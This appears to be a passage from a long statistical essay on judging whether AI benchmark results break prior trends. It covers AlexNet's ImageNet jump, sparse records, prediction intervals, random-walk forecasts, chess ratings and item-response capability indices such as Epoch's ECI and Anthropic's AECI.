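| Mean of the top three teams | 35.5 | 30.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Median of teams that entered both years | 44.6 | 36.0 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Cut-off for the best quarter of teams | 45.6 | 29.7 | 15.9 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Median of all teams | 58.3 | 33.5 | 24.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The median team's rate implies that AlexNet was more than half a year late, which is hard to believe. A straight line fitted to all 15 results is no more believable, since it falls by 21 points a year and would have reached zero error in less than two years.

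The median error fell mainly because the weaker teams left. Seven of the 11 teams in 2010 got more than half the photographs wrong, compared with one of the four in 2011. Only three teams entered both contests, and their median error fell by 8.6 points. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement in the overall median therefore came from a change in who took part.

The winners' trend has a similar problem, because NEC won in 2010 and did not enter in 2011. The 2011 winner, Xerox's European research centre (XRCE), had come second in 2010 with 33.6 percent error. XRCE cut its error by 7.8 points in 2011, while the record fell by only 2.4. If NEC had returned and improved by 4 points, to 24.2 percent, AlexNet would have been about one year ahead of trend on raw error instead of 2.9.

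Still, some of XRCE's improvement was probably catching up, and copying what works is easier than finding something better. A follower's rate of improvement can therefore be misleading. The University of Tokyo's team cut its error from 36.0 percent in 2011 to 26.2 percent in 2012. That 9.8-point improvement was slightly larger than AlexNet's improvement on the record, but AlexNet was clearly the bigger advance. The winners' rate is the right kind to use for judging a leader, even though in this case it depends on one team's decision to stay away.

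### What the runner-up shows

Tokyo's 26.2 percent was the second-best result in 2012, so without AlexNet the contest would have produced no new record. The trend from the two earlier winners predicted 23.4 percent. Counting 2012 as a flat year halves the prior rate to 1.2 points a year, and at that rate the old methods would have needed another 7.8 years to reach AlexNet's score. If progress is measured in log error, they would have needed 10.2 years, enough to make AlexNet a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

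This is no longer strictly a prior trend, because it uses results from the same contest as AlexNet, but it still helps show what the old methods could do by 2012. At least four of the five other teams used Fisher vectors, a way of summarising an image's features that XRCE had already used in 2010.

A bigger worry is that the 2012 test may have been harder than the 2011 one. In the team descriptions published with the results (ImageNet, 2012), XRCE reports that a new training strategy improved its results on the validation images by about 2 percent. But its error rate on the contest's test rose from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 27.1 percent in 2012. The extra dog breeds may have made the task more difficult, though XRCE could also have changed its system in other ways. If XRCE meant two percentage points and nothing else about its system had changed, the new test was 3.3 points harder. The runner-up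 would then have scored 22.9 percent on the 2011 test, slightly better than the old trend predicted, and AlexNet's lead over the old methods would be 3.7 years on raw error instead of 7.8.

Comparing each winner with its rivals in the same year avoids the question of difficulty. AlexNet was 3.7 standard deviations better than the average of the other five teams, while the 2010 winner led its rivals by 2.1 and the 2011 winner by 1.3. These are very small samples, but the best of six equally good entrants should be only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so AlexNet's lead was clearly more than luck. Converting that lead into a number of years still requires a prior rate.

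### False jumps from missing records

NEC's absence in 2011 is a mild case of a missing record. The cotton gin data in AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* are a much worse case. They give the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. Most of the figures are second- or third-hand, and each has the date of the claim, which may be much later than the date of the machine.

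In these data, productivity grew by about 0.05 percent a year until a foot-powered gin appeared in 1747, and by about 4 percent a year afterwards. Productivity takes almost 1,400 years to double at the slower rate and only 18 years at the faster one. Judged by the slower rate, any machine twice as good as the last one in the data will look about 1,400 years early, minus the time since that last entry. If nobody recorded the output of several intermediate machines, the slow rate and the jump are both wrong.

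Errors of this kind also affect estimates of later jumps. AI Impacts calculates that an improved version of Eli Whitney's 1793 gin, which appeared two years later, was 23 years ahead of trend. But this assumes the faster growth rate, which rests on the doubtful early figures. If people were already using equally good foot gins decades before 1747, growth between then and Whitney's gin was slower, and Whitney's jump should be larger.

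The data contain no credible figure for Whitney's original machine either. AI Impacts reasons that if the original accounted for half of the progress since the previous record, it was 13 years ahead of trend and the improved version no longer passes the ten-year mark. Adding that one missing figure would then move the discontinuity from the improved version to the original and cut its size almost in half.

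AI benchmarks are better documented than eighteenth-century cotton gins, but their histories also have gaps. Papers With Code, the website from which Ott and colleagues took their data, was by far the largest collection of benchmark results, but it couldn't cover all of them. Results that came too late to be records are especially easy to lose. Grace similarly guesses that there are many unremarkable superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, and that one becomes famous only if it is discovered before more exciting ones. A history compiled from memorable results may therefore represent the records fairly but the typical attempt poorly.

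### How competition for records can smooth the curve

Competition can make progress look more gradual than it was. A team with a much better method only has to beat the record to publish, so it may stop tuning once it is slightly ahead. Batch normalisation, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, is a possible example. The paper that introduced it lowered the best error rate on ImageNet only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent, although removing the technique from later networks would have made them much worse. If so, much of its benefit appeared in later records, as other researchers combined it with their own improvements.

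This explanation requires researchers to know what score they have to beat, as they do on a public leaderboard. In ImageNet's annual contest, however, Russakovsky and colleagues report that the organisers revealed the results only at the end. Teams therefore had every reason to submit the best system they could, and AlexNet beat the old record by 9.4 points. Even researchers who know the record don't always stop just beyond it. ResNet won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57 percent, well below the 4.82 percent reported in the batch normalisation paper.

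If the argument is right, a smooth series of records is only weak evidence that the underlying methods improved smoothly. The smoothness might partly reflect how researchers earn credit, and the pattern could change if developers cared less about narrowly beating a public benchmark. But when many well-funded groups compete to improve an established technology, even small gains are worth having, and someone will usually make them before a large one builds up. In that case, the records are smooth because the best available system does improve in small steps.

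## How uncertain is a rate estimated from two to five earlier results?

AlexNet's jump on raw error is 2.9 years. It would rise to 5.7 years if the 2010 winner's error rate were one point lower, either to adjust for a harder test that year or because the team had done slightly better. If the rate were one point higher, the jump would fall only to 1.8 years. With a 2010 error rate of 26.6 percent, AlexNet would count as a ten-year discontinuity, and with 25.8 percent there would be no earlier progress to divide by.

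We can ask how many years early AlexNet was, but also whether it was early at all, since the old trend might have produced a year that good. Standard statistical methods can answer both questions, but they require a measure of how irregular progress normally is, which two results don't provide.

### The margin of error on a line

The usual way to estimate a rate from several results is least squares, which finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the results. If x is the year, y is the score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, the slope of that line is

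b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

Unlike AI Impacts' end-point method, least squares uses all the results, though it gives more weight to those near the ends.

The amount by which the results scatter around the line indicates how far to trust the slope. *Inference for Regression* estimates this scatter as s, where

s² = Σ(distance of each result from the line)² / (n − 2)

and n is the number of results. The divisor, n − 2, is the number of degrees of freedom. A line has two adjustable features, its height and its slope, so it can always pass exactly through two results. Only when there are three or more can the results miss the line and reveal any scatter. Three results leave one degree of freedom and five leave three. AlexNet's two predecessors leave none, and the formula for s² becomes zero divided by zero.

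The slope's standard error, which is the typical size of its error, is s / √Σ(x − x̄)². To judge a new result, one needs a prediction interval, the range in which the next result should fall if the trend continues. The formula in Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* is

forecast ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x_new − x̄)² / Σ(x − x̄)²)

The 1 under the root accounts for scatter in the new result, and 1/n accounts for error in the line's height. The last term accounts for error in the slope, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The multiplier t accounts for error in s. For a 95 percent interval, t is 1.96 when the history is very long. Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution* gives 3.2 for five results, 4.3 for four and 12.7 for three. The value for three is so large because three results can easily line up by luck, which makes s far too small.

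### Five earlier results or three

Suppose the record scores on a test in years 0 to 4 were 20, 26, 29, 37 and 40 percent, and a new system scores 60 percent in year 5. One analyst fits a line to all five earlier results, and others fit one to only the last four or three. The table gives the size of the jump as how many years after year 5 the fitted line would reach 60 percent.

| Earlier results used | Slope (points a year) | 95% range for slope | Forecast for year 5 | 95% prediction interval | Jump (years) | 95% range for jump (years) |
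|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5.1 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 45.7 | 39.7 to 51.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 to 5.1 |
| Last four | 5.0 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 to 56.3 | 2.9 | 0.5 to 11.6 |
| Last three | 5.5 | −12.8 to 23.8 | 46.3 | −1.0 to 93.7 | 2.5 | No limits |

AI Impacts' formula gives similar best estimates with five earlier results (3.0 years) and with three (2.6 years). But with five, a score of 60 is a clear departure from the trend. It is eight points above the top of the 95 percent interval and would be outside a 99 percent interval too. With three, it is well inside an interval that covers nearly every possible score. Reporting only that the system was "about three years early" hides this difference.

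The interval from three results is about eight times as wide as the one from five. The larger multiplier accounts for a factor of four. The last three results happen to scatter more around their line, which accounts for a factor of 1.6. The rest comes from the greater uncertainty in a shorter line.

An interval from three results is also very unstable. If the year 3 score had been 35 instead of 37, the slope of the last three results would still be 5.5, but they would lie almost exactly on a line. The prediction interval would shrink to between 36 and 55, so 60 would now count as a departure. The two-point change would not affect AI Impacts' formula, which ignores the middle result.

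### Why the number of years is less certain than the slope

The jump estimates in the last column of the table are less reliable than the other estimates because the jump is a ratio with the slope in the denominator. With four earlier results, the slope is 5 points a year, give or take 3, and the jump ranges from half a year to more than eleven years. That range includes both a trivial lead and a ten-year discontinuity. It extends 2.4 years below the best estimate and 8.7 years above it, because slopes close to zero make the jump very large.

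To get the range for the jump, we find the dates at which a score of 60 would fall inside the prediction interval. With five earlier results, those dates run from about year 6.4 to year 10.1, so a system that reached 60 in year 5 was between 1.4 and 5.1 years early. This is a case of Fieller's theorem, the classic method for putting limits on a ratio. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) includes an example of the same kind of problem, in which a researcher fits a line and wants to know at which x to expect a certain y.

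The theorem avoids dividing by the uncertain quantity. Suppose A and B are two estimates with normally distributed errors, and we want to know the ratio of the true values behind them. If that ratio is ρ, then A − ρB should be zero apart from random error. The theorem therefore keeps every value of ρ for which

|A − ρB| ≤ t × standard error of (A − ρB)

and rejects the rest. When B is clearly different from zero, the values that remain form an ordinary interval. When it isn't, they go on without limit.

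The last three results in the example illustrate this. The 95 percent range for their slope includes zero, and their prediction interval widens faster than the fitted line rises. A score of 60 is inside the interval at every date, even in year 3, when the actual record was 37. The calculation therefore rules out no jump, forwards or backwards.

In an intermediate case, where the new system had scored 100, three earlier results would be enough to exclude jumps between about −6.6 and 0.3 years. The theorem would still allow jumps below −6.6 years, because the data allow a falling trend that passed 100 long ago. Records don't fall, so one can dismiss that possibility and conclude that the system would be at least four months early. The jump would still have no upper limit, because slopes just above zero are entirely possible.

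*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) cites proofs that if a method always gives finite limits, its real confidence level can be arbitrarily far from the stated one. One common shortcut, which Franz calls the Taylor method, treats the ratio as approximately a linear function of its numerator and denominator. For the last three results, it gives a jump of 2.5 years, plus or minus 16. That range looks uninformative, but even its finite limits are only a product of the approximation. The shortcut works well when the denominator is far from zero.

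Leaving out AI benchmarks with no clear prior trend doesn't help either. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence limits are finite, the confidence level of the ratios they report can be arbitrarily low. Something similar could easily happen if analysts dropped these benchmarks and published jumps for the rest with ordinary margins of error.

Averaging jump sizes is risky too. If the denominator has normally distributed errors, the ratio has no expected value, because denominators very close to zero occasionally produce arbitrarily large ratios. Franz describes an extreme case in which the average of any number of such ratios is no more informative than a single one. A median jump is safer, since one extreme value can't move it far. Reporting how many points the new result was above its forecast is safer still, because it requires no division. In the five-result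 example, the new result was 14.3 points above its forecast, plus or minus 6.

### When good years have lasting effects

Regression treats the trend as a fixed line and each year's deviation from it as independent. An unusually good year therefore has no effect on the next, and regression predicts that the next result will return to the line. In a random walk with drift, each result is the previous result plus a steady rate and a random shock. Each shock carries over into later results, so after an unusually good year the model predicts that progress will continue from the new level.

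Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a random-walk model on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors and Japanese beer. They used the logarithm of cost, so a steady rate means the same percentage fall each year. They estimated this rate from the first and last points in the window, as AI Impacts does. In a random walk, this estimate is the average yearly change, because the middle results cancel out when the changes are added. The method would look crude if the trend were a fixed line with noise around it.

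Suppose the history contains m yearly changes, and K is their estimated standard deviation. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even if one knew the rate exactly. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated rate. The two terms contribute equally when a forecast goes as many years ahead as the history goes back, and error in the rate contributes more in longer forecasts.

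The fraction at the front allows for error in K. It is 1.15 for sixteen yearly changes, 2 for five and 3 for four. For three changes, the expected squared error is infinite, so the formula needs at least four changes (five results). One can still calculate a 95 percent interval from fewer changes, using the same table of multipliers with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the worked example, the yearly changes were 6, 3, 8 and 3 points, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.4. The forecast for year 5 is therefore 45, with a 95 percent interval from 36 to 54. A score of 60 is still a departure from the trend, though less clearly than under regression, because a 99 percent interval would now include it. With only the last three results, the 95 percent interval runs from −10 to 101, which includes every possible score on the test.

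Farmer and Lafond tested their formula by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the five preceding yearly changes. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the formula gives for independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond could explain the difference by assuming that a good year tends to be followed by another good year. If the same were true of the worked example, its interval would widen to about 33 to 57, which still excludes 60. Forecasts also became more accurate as the history was lengthened from four yearly changes to sixteen.

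More variables to choose from may not make up for having few results. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on the date with forecasts based on a product's total output so far, using five yearly changes for both. In the vast majority of cases, the two forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

These results apply only partly to AI benchmarks. Farmer and Lafond studied costs, which can rise or fall, whereas a benchmark record can only stay the same or improve. Normally distributed shocks therefore poorly describe a series of records with long flat stretches. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies because the data didn't clearly show improvement. The same test would exclude many short benchmark histories, and those would be the ones most likely to produce huge jumps. Farmer and Lafond call their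 series short, but these often have 15 or 20 points, compared with the two to five results considered here.

Still, we can reasonably expect lasting shocks in AI, because researchers don't forget a technique that works. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast more accurately than a fixed line on average, especially over short periods. For a benchmark with five earlier results, it seems sensible to calculate an interval from each model and call a new result a departure only if it is outside both.

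### Noise in the scores themselves

Part of the scatter comes from the test rather than from progress. If a test's questions resemble a random sample from a large pool, a score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At a score of 50 percent, this is 9 percentage points for a 30-question test and 2.2 for a 500-question test. The difference between two systems that answer the same questions is usually somewhat more precise than these figures suggest, because both tend to fail on the hard ones.

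This noise makes it much harder to estimate a rate from a small test. Suppose one system scores 45 percent and another scores 55 percent a year later, each on a different set of 30 questions. The estimated rate is 10 points a year, but the 95 percent range runs from about −15 to 35. With 500 questions each, it runs from about 4 to 16.

The number of questions on a test also gives information about the uncertainty that the trend can't. In the worked example, the five earlier results missed their line by only 1.3 points on average. On a 30-question test, sampling noise alone should make them miss by about 8 points, so the close fit would be a coincidence. A prediction interval calculated from sampling noise would run from about 21 to 71, so a score of 60 would no longer be a departure from the trend, even with five earlier results. On a 500-question test, the same calculation gives 40 to 52,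 almost exactly the interval calculated from the scatter.

If we use the sampling noise of a 500-question test, the interval for the last three results is 39 to 54, compared with −1 to 94 before. The interval narrows mostly because the multiplier falls from 12.7 to 1.96 when we know the noise in advance and don't have to estimate it from one degree of freedom. But the narrower interval is correct only if the underlying progress is perfectly steady and the test is the only source of scatter, so it gives a lower limit on the uncertainty.

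ImageNet shows how much the two kinds of uncertainty can differ. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2012 runner-up's error rate between 25.7 and 26.7 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, which implies a standard error of about 0.14 points. If the 2010 and 2011 winners' error rates were equally precise, the range from sampling noise for AlexNet's jump on raw error is about 2.3 to 3.8 years. A one-point difference in the 2010 result would be about seven standard errors, far too large to attribute to the random choice of test images.

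However, the 2010 result could easily have been a point different for other reasons, such as the winning team having another month to work or a stronger team entering. A more precise test can't measure how much progress normally varies from one year to the next, which is what matters here. A random walk with the same rate forecasts 23.4 percent error for 2012, and AlexNet beat that by 7 points. AlexNet's result was outside the 95 percent interval only if the yearly shocks had a standard deviation below 2.5 points. That limit is about as large as the whole improvement from 2010 to 2011, so the shocks may well have been small enough, but the two earlier contests contain no evidence either way.

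### A four-year jump in computer chess

Computer chess had a jump about the same size as AlexNet's, but after a much longer history of results. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against each other in thousands of games and gave them Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each should win. The best program's rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 2,935 at the end of 2007, or 57 points a year. In 2008 it rose by 303 points, to 3,238. That is 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate in one year, so the new leader was 4.3 years early. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* calls this a four-year discontinuity, notable because progress was otherwise very regular.

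The 23 year-end ratings from 1984 to 2007 fall close to a straight line. The line rises 53 points a year, with a margin of error of 3, and the ratings scatter around it by 44 points, less than a year's progress. The prediction interval for 2008 runs from 2,926 to 3,125, so the actual rating of 3,238, about four years early, is a clear departure from the trend. AlexNet was also about four years early, measured by log error, but nobody can calculate a comparable interval for it.

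The chess ratings can also be used to test trends based on only two earlier results. I compared each year's leader with the trend through the two previous year-end ratings. Of the 21 results from 1986 to 2007, three were further ahead of trend than AlexNet's 2.9 years. The 2001 leader was 6.8 years early and the 2006 leader 10.8, because the top rating had risen little the year before. The 1987 leader was infinitely early, because the same program had led with the same rating in 1985 and 1986, making the trend flat. When the trend is measured from 1984 instead, none of the 21 is more than 1.3 years early.

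Even on a trend this smooth, comparing each result with two predecessors gives a false alarm about one time in seven. Image recognition may have been more or less regular than chess, but ordinary variation can produce a three-year jump over two earlier results. AlexNet's lead over the other teams in 2012 is stronger evidence that it was exceptional.

The measurement can change even in a long history. AI Impacts notes that the association moved some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points then. If the new hardware gave Deep Rybka 3 the same advantage, its rating on the old hardware would have been 3,118, which is just inside the prediction interval and only about two years early.

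### How many earlier results are enough?

AI Impacts requires at least two earlier results, which is enough to define a rate but not to estimate how reliable it is. When judging whether a possible discontinuity was robust, the group also considered, among other things, whether at least five data points came before it. For example, Columbus's second voyage crossed the Atlantic so much faster than his first that it was more than 1,400 years ahead of trend. The group rejected this jump because the trend, which consisted of two earlier crossings, was too short.

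Five was not a strict minimum. Grace counted the Pyramid of Djoser as robust, although the data had only three earlier structures. A large enough jump can be outside even a very wide interval. The table shows how far above the forecast the next result must be, in multiples of the scatter s, to leave the 95 percent prediction interval, assuming equally spaced results around a straight line.

| Earlier results | Degrees of freedom | Multiplier t | Distance needed (multiples of s) |
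|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | None | Undefined |
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 | 23.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 8 | 6 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The fourth result reduces the distance by more than two-thirds and the fifth by another third. After that, it shrinks much more slowly. Five results are therefore a sensible minimum for claiming that an AI result departed from its trend, and Farmer and Lafond's formula only works with at least five. With three or four, one can still report the jump, but only with its interval. With two, one should give the range from several plausible changes to the earlier scores, as with AlexNet's 1.8 to 5.7 years, and say that it isn't a confidence interval.

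The slope's standard error depends on how much time the results cover as well as how many there are. If the five results in the worked example had arrived over six months instead of four years, with the same annual rate and the same scatter, the standard error would be eight times as large. The slope would be 5.1 points a year, give or take 10.5, and the jump would have no upper limit. AI developers often release several models within a few months, so a new benchmark can quickly meet a five-result minimum without giving a usable rate. Results from closely related models add even less information, because whatever makes one of them unusually good probably affects the others too.

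Requiring a minimum number of earlier results also doesn't protect against choosing which new result to judge after seeing the scores. When a trend continues unchanged, one new result in forty should land above a 95 percent interval by chance. Someone who follows forty benchmarks and writes about the most surprising result will therefore find about one false departure in each round, however long the histories are.

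Health researchers face a similar problem when they use an interrupted time series, which compares the trend in an outcome such as hospital infections before and after a new policy. A common minimum is three measurements before the change and three after, though stricter guides set it at eight on each side. Even three later measurements can show whether a sudden improvement lasted. The newest record on an AI benchmark has no later results, so the evidence that it broke the trend has to come from the results before it.

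## Can a short record be lengthened with other data?

A benchmark published this year has no results from 2023, but an analyst can still run many 2023 models on it and date each score by the model's release. This adds years to the record in a few days. The analyst can also link the benchmark to older ones through models with scores on both, or assume that progress on it has been about as fast as on similar benchmarks. These methods make a prior trend easier to estimate, but they rely on assumptions that the analyst can't check with the benchmark's own few results.

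### Running old models on the new test

Running old models on the benchmark gives the most direct evidence, because every score comes from that benchmark. It also avoids the problem ImageNet had when its categories changed between contests, since old and new models can answer the same questions.

The score still depends on how one runs the model. In one case, Epoch AI's average of 55 percent over 16 runs did not match the published score. Epoch AI attributed the difference to evaluation settings, and noted that people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

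Many recent tests give the model a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and see the results, and the choice of scaffold can matter much more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test of how many times faster a model can make code run. With the standard scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 252 times, its successor Opus 4.6 reached 190, and Mythos Preview reached 399. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached 427. Its score was therefore less than half of Mythos Preview's standard-scaffold score with one scaffold and slightly above it with the other. Anthropic gives no figure for Mythos Preview with the experimental scaffold.

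An old model can fail in a scaffold designed for today's models for trivial reasons, such as being unable to write commands in the expected format. If this affects only the oldest models, the estimated prior rate will be too high and the new model's estimated jump too small. If it affects the model just before the new one, the estimated jump will be too large. Adapting the scaffold to each model helps, but a 2023 model with 2026 tools may reach a score that nobody could have obtained in 2023.

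Even a small revision of a test can change the direction of a trend when models' scores are close. On the old version of a virology test, Anthropic measured 56 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 59 percent for Claude Opus 5, which came out later. On an updated version, Mythos 5 scored 59 percent and Opus 5 scored 55. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a prior trend drawn through the two models would rise on the old version and fall on the updated one.

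Outsiders usually can't run a retired model unless the developer has published its weights, so the older models still available for testing may not have been the leaders of their time. Suppose the best models scored 30 percent in 2023 and 50 in 2025, and a new one scores 80 in 2026. The new model is two years ahead of trend. If the 2023 leader can no longer be run and the best available model from that year scores 20, the estimated prior rate rises from 10 points a year to 15, and the new model appears only one year ahead.

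The most serious distortion comes from the choice of questions. Test makers often discard questions that current models can answer, because a test those models already pass is of little use. For Adversarial NLI, a 2019 test of language understanding, the makers had people write questions to fool the models of the day. For example, the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026 might answer 20, 40 and 60 questions from a pool of 100, with each model answering everything its predecessor could. Progress on the pool is steady. But if the makers keep only the 60 questions that the 2025 model failed, the first two models score zero and the 2026 model scores 33 percent. The trend through the first two scores is flat, so it would never reach 33 percent.

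An old model will solve a few questions that its successor misses, so the trend on the selected questions may even slope downward. Leaving out the model that the makers used to filter the questions helps only partly, because related models tend to fail on the same questions.

Old models also can't show how fast the record would have risen if the benchmark had existed earlier, because nobody was trying to do well on it then. Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train for it, and scores may rise faster without any improvement in general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect by estimating models' abilities separately from benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores and benchmarks on which they had not. The estimates from the first group were higher by about two and a half months of progress, but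 random splits of the benchmarks often produced a difference that large. The effect may therefore be small, although reporting a score is only a rough sign of having trained for the test.

### Linking tests through shared models

If a test is too hard, every old model scores zero, so running them adds nothing. An easier test could distinguish them, and a capability index puts the easy and hard tests on one scale.

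The underlying method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. It gives the probability of success as

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. In education, an item is usually a single question. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one item and its average score as p, because results for single questions often aren't available.

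Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the role of the slope parameter *a* with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML (*a* = 0.08) and ARC-AGI (*a* = 0.21). A model has to gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side is the log-odds of the score, so log-odds rise in a straight line with ability. This lets us link two tests by hand. In the table, model A took only the easy test, model C took only the hard one, and model B took both.

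| Model | Year | Easy test | Log-odds | Hard test | Log-odds | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 50% | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| B | 2025 | 88% | 2 | 27% | −1 | 2 |
| C | 2026 | – | – | 88% | 2 | 5 |

Suppose a is 1 for both tests, and set the difficulty of the easy test at 0. A model's ability then equals its log-odds on the easy test, which puts A at 0 and B at 2. B's log-odds on the hard test are −1, so the hard test must be one unit above B, at 3. C's log-odds on the hard test are 2, which puts C at 5. Ability rose by 2 in the first year and 3 in the second, so C is half a year ahead of trend. On the hard test alone, B is C's only predecessor, and a single earlier score can't give a trend to compare C with.

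The link between the two tests depends entirely on B. If B had scored 94 percent on the easy test instead of 88, C's jump would shrink from six months to about one. We also can't tell from the four scores how sharply the hard test separates models, which is the value of a. If a is 2 on that test, its difficulty is 2.5, C's ability is 3.5, and C is three months late. A second model that took both tests would settle the value of a in principle, but Model A should score about 5 percent on the hard test if a is 1 and about 1 percent if a is 2, a difference of only four answers on a 100-question test.

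The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix them with WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, while Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Neither choice affects a jump measured in years, because the zero point and unit size cancel in the formula.

### The Rosetta Stone paper

Ho and colleagues applied this method to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. After leaving out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer, they had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They then fitted the abilities, difficulties and values of a that best predicted all the scores at once, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't build in a trend.

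The abilities of record-setting models nevertheless rose fairly steadily, by 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). GPT-5 was 0.14 units above o3, the previous best, which is about three months of progress at that rate. It came out just under four months after o3, so it was roughly on trend on this index. However, GPT-5 itself contributed to the estimated rate.

A single ability estimate per model predicted scores reasonably well, accounting for 81 percent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The index also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, accounted for 97 percent on their own, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and Ho and colleagues warn that such a close fit is much easier to get from so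 few points.

A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-curve did. This supports Lewis's point that the scores don't determine which curve to use.

One purpose of a longer series is to detect quickly when progress speeds up. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the rate of progress doubled at a known date. In their example settings, 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities, fitted a line with one bend to the record-setting models, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was sufficiently steeper than the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months when every model sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four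 times as long.

Detecting acceleration this quickly comes with frequent false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still raised an alarm 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the settings. If one period in five contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, only about 40 percent of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation, which seems right. Real data are also likely to be less orderly than the simulations, in which each model has a single true ability.

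### Weak points of an index

A score near 0 or 100 percent gives little information about ability. By the formula, a one-point change in score corresponds to about five times as much change in ability near 95 percent as near 50 percent. On WeirdML, a one-point error in a score of 95 percent would move the ability estimate by 2.6 index points. That is about two months of progress at the rate of 15 points a year that Epoch AI finds since April 2024.

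The newest model is usually the one being judged, and it is also the most likely to score near a benchmark's ceiling. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its own version of the index, the AECI, were below Mythos Preview's level, which made the model's score more uncertain. But on newer and harder benchmarks, most models score close to zero, and Ho and colleagues think this probably leads to overestimates of the benchmarks' difficulty. The first model to do well on one may then get too much credit.

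Scores on the public index are uncertain too. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval covers about five and a half months of progress. This uncertainty could easily make a model appear three months early.

The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the annual rate stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95 percent of cases. But people don't choose benchmarks at random. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. Adding more coding tests would therefore put a new Claude model further ahead. Anthropic calls benchmark selection its greatest uncertainty, and says that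 another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

Mythos Preview, for example, made a striking leap in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. However, it scales its domain indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so the cyber index can show that a model is unusually good at cybersecurity for its general level, but not how fast cybersecurity skills have improved over the years.

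Groups of tests can also be linked by very little data. The AECI combines about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, with hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a small number of evaluations and models connect the two parts, as model B does in the example above, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with the public index. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch AI tends to test frontier models first, so its coverage of smaller models is patchier. This makes a trend through all models less reliable but matters little for a trend through records.

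A trend built from hundreds of benchmarks can still have few points in time. Anthropic draws its trend only through its own record-setting models, and acknowledges that this leaves a small number of points.

Each update can also change earlier scores. Epoch AI fits all its data jointly, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. In the example above, suppose a fourth model took both tests and its results showed that a is 2 on the hard test. C's ability would fall from 5 to 3.5, and its jump would change from six months early to three months late. Anthropic also refits the whole AECI with each new snapshot, and reports that the resulting shifts are well within its error bars.

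Refitting the index with a new model's results changes the estimated difficulty of the tests, so the trend through earlier models isn't strictly a prior trend. Refitting the index at each past release date, with only the data available at the time, avoids this problem. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it appeared.

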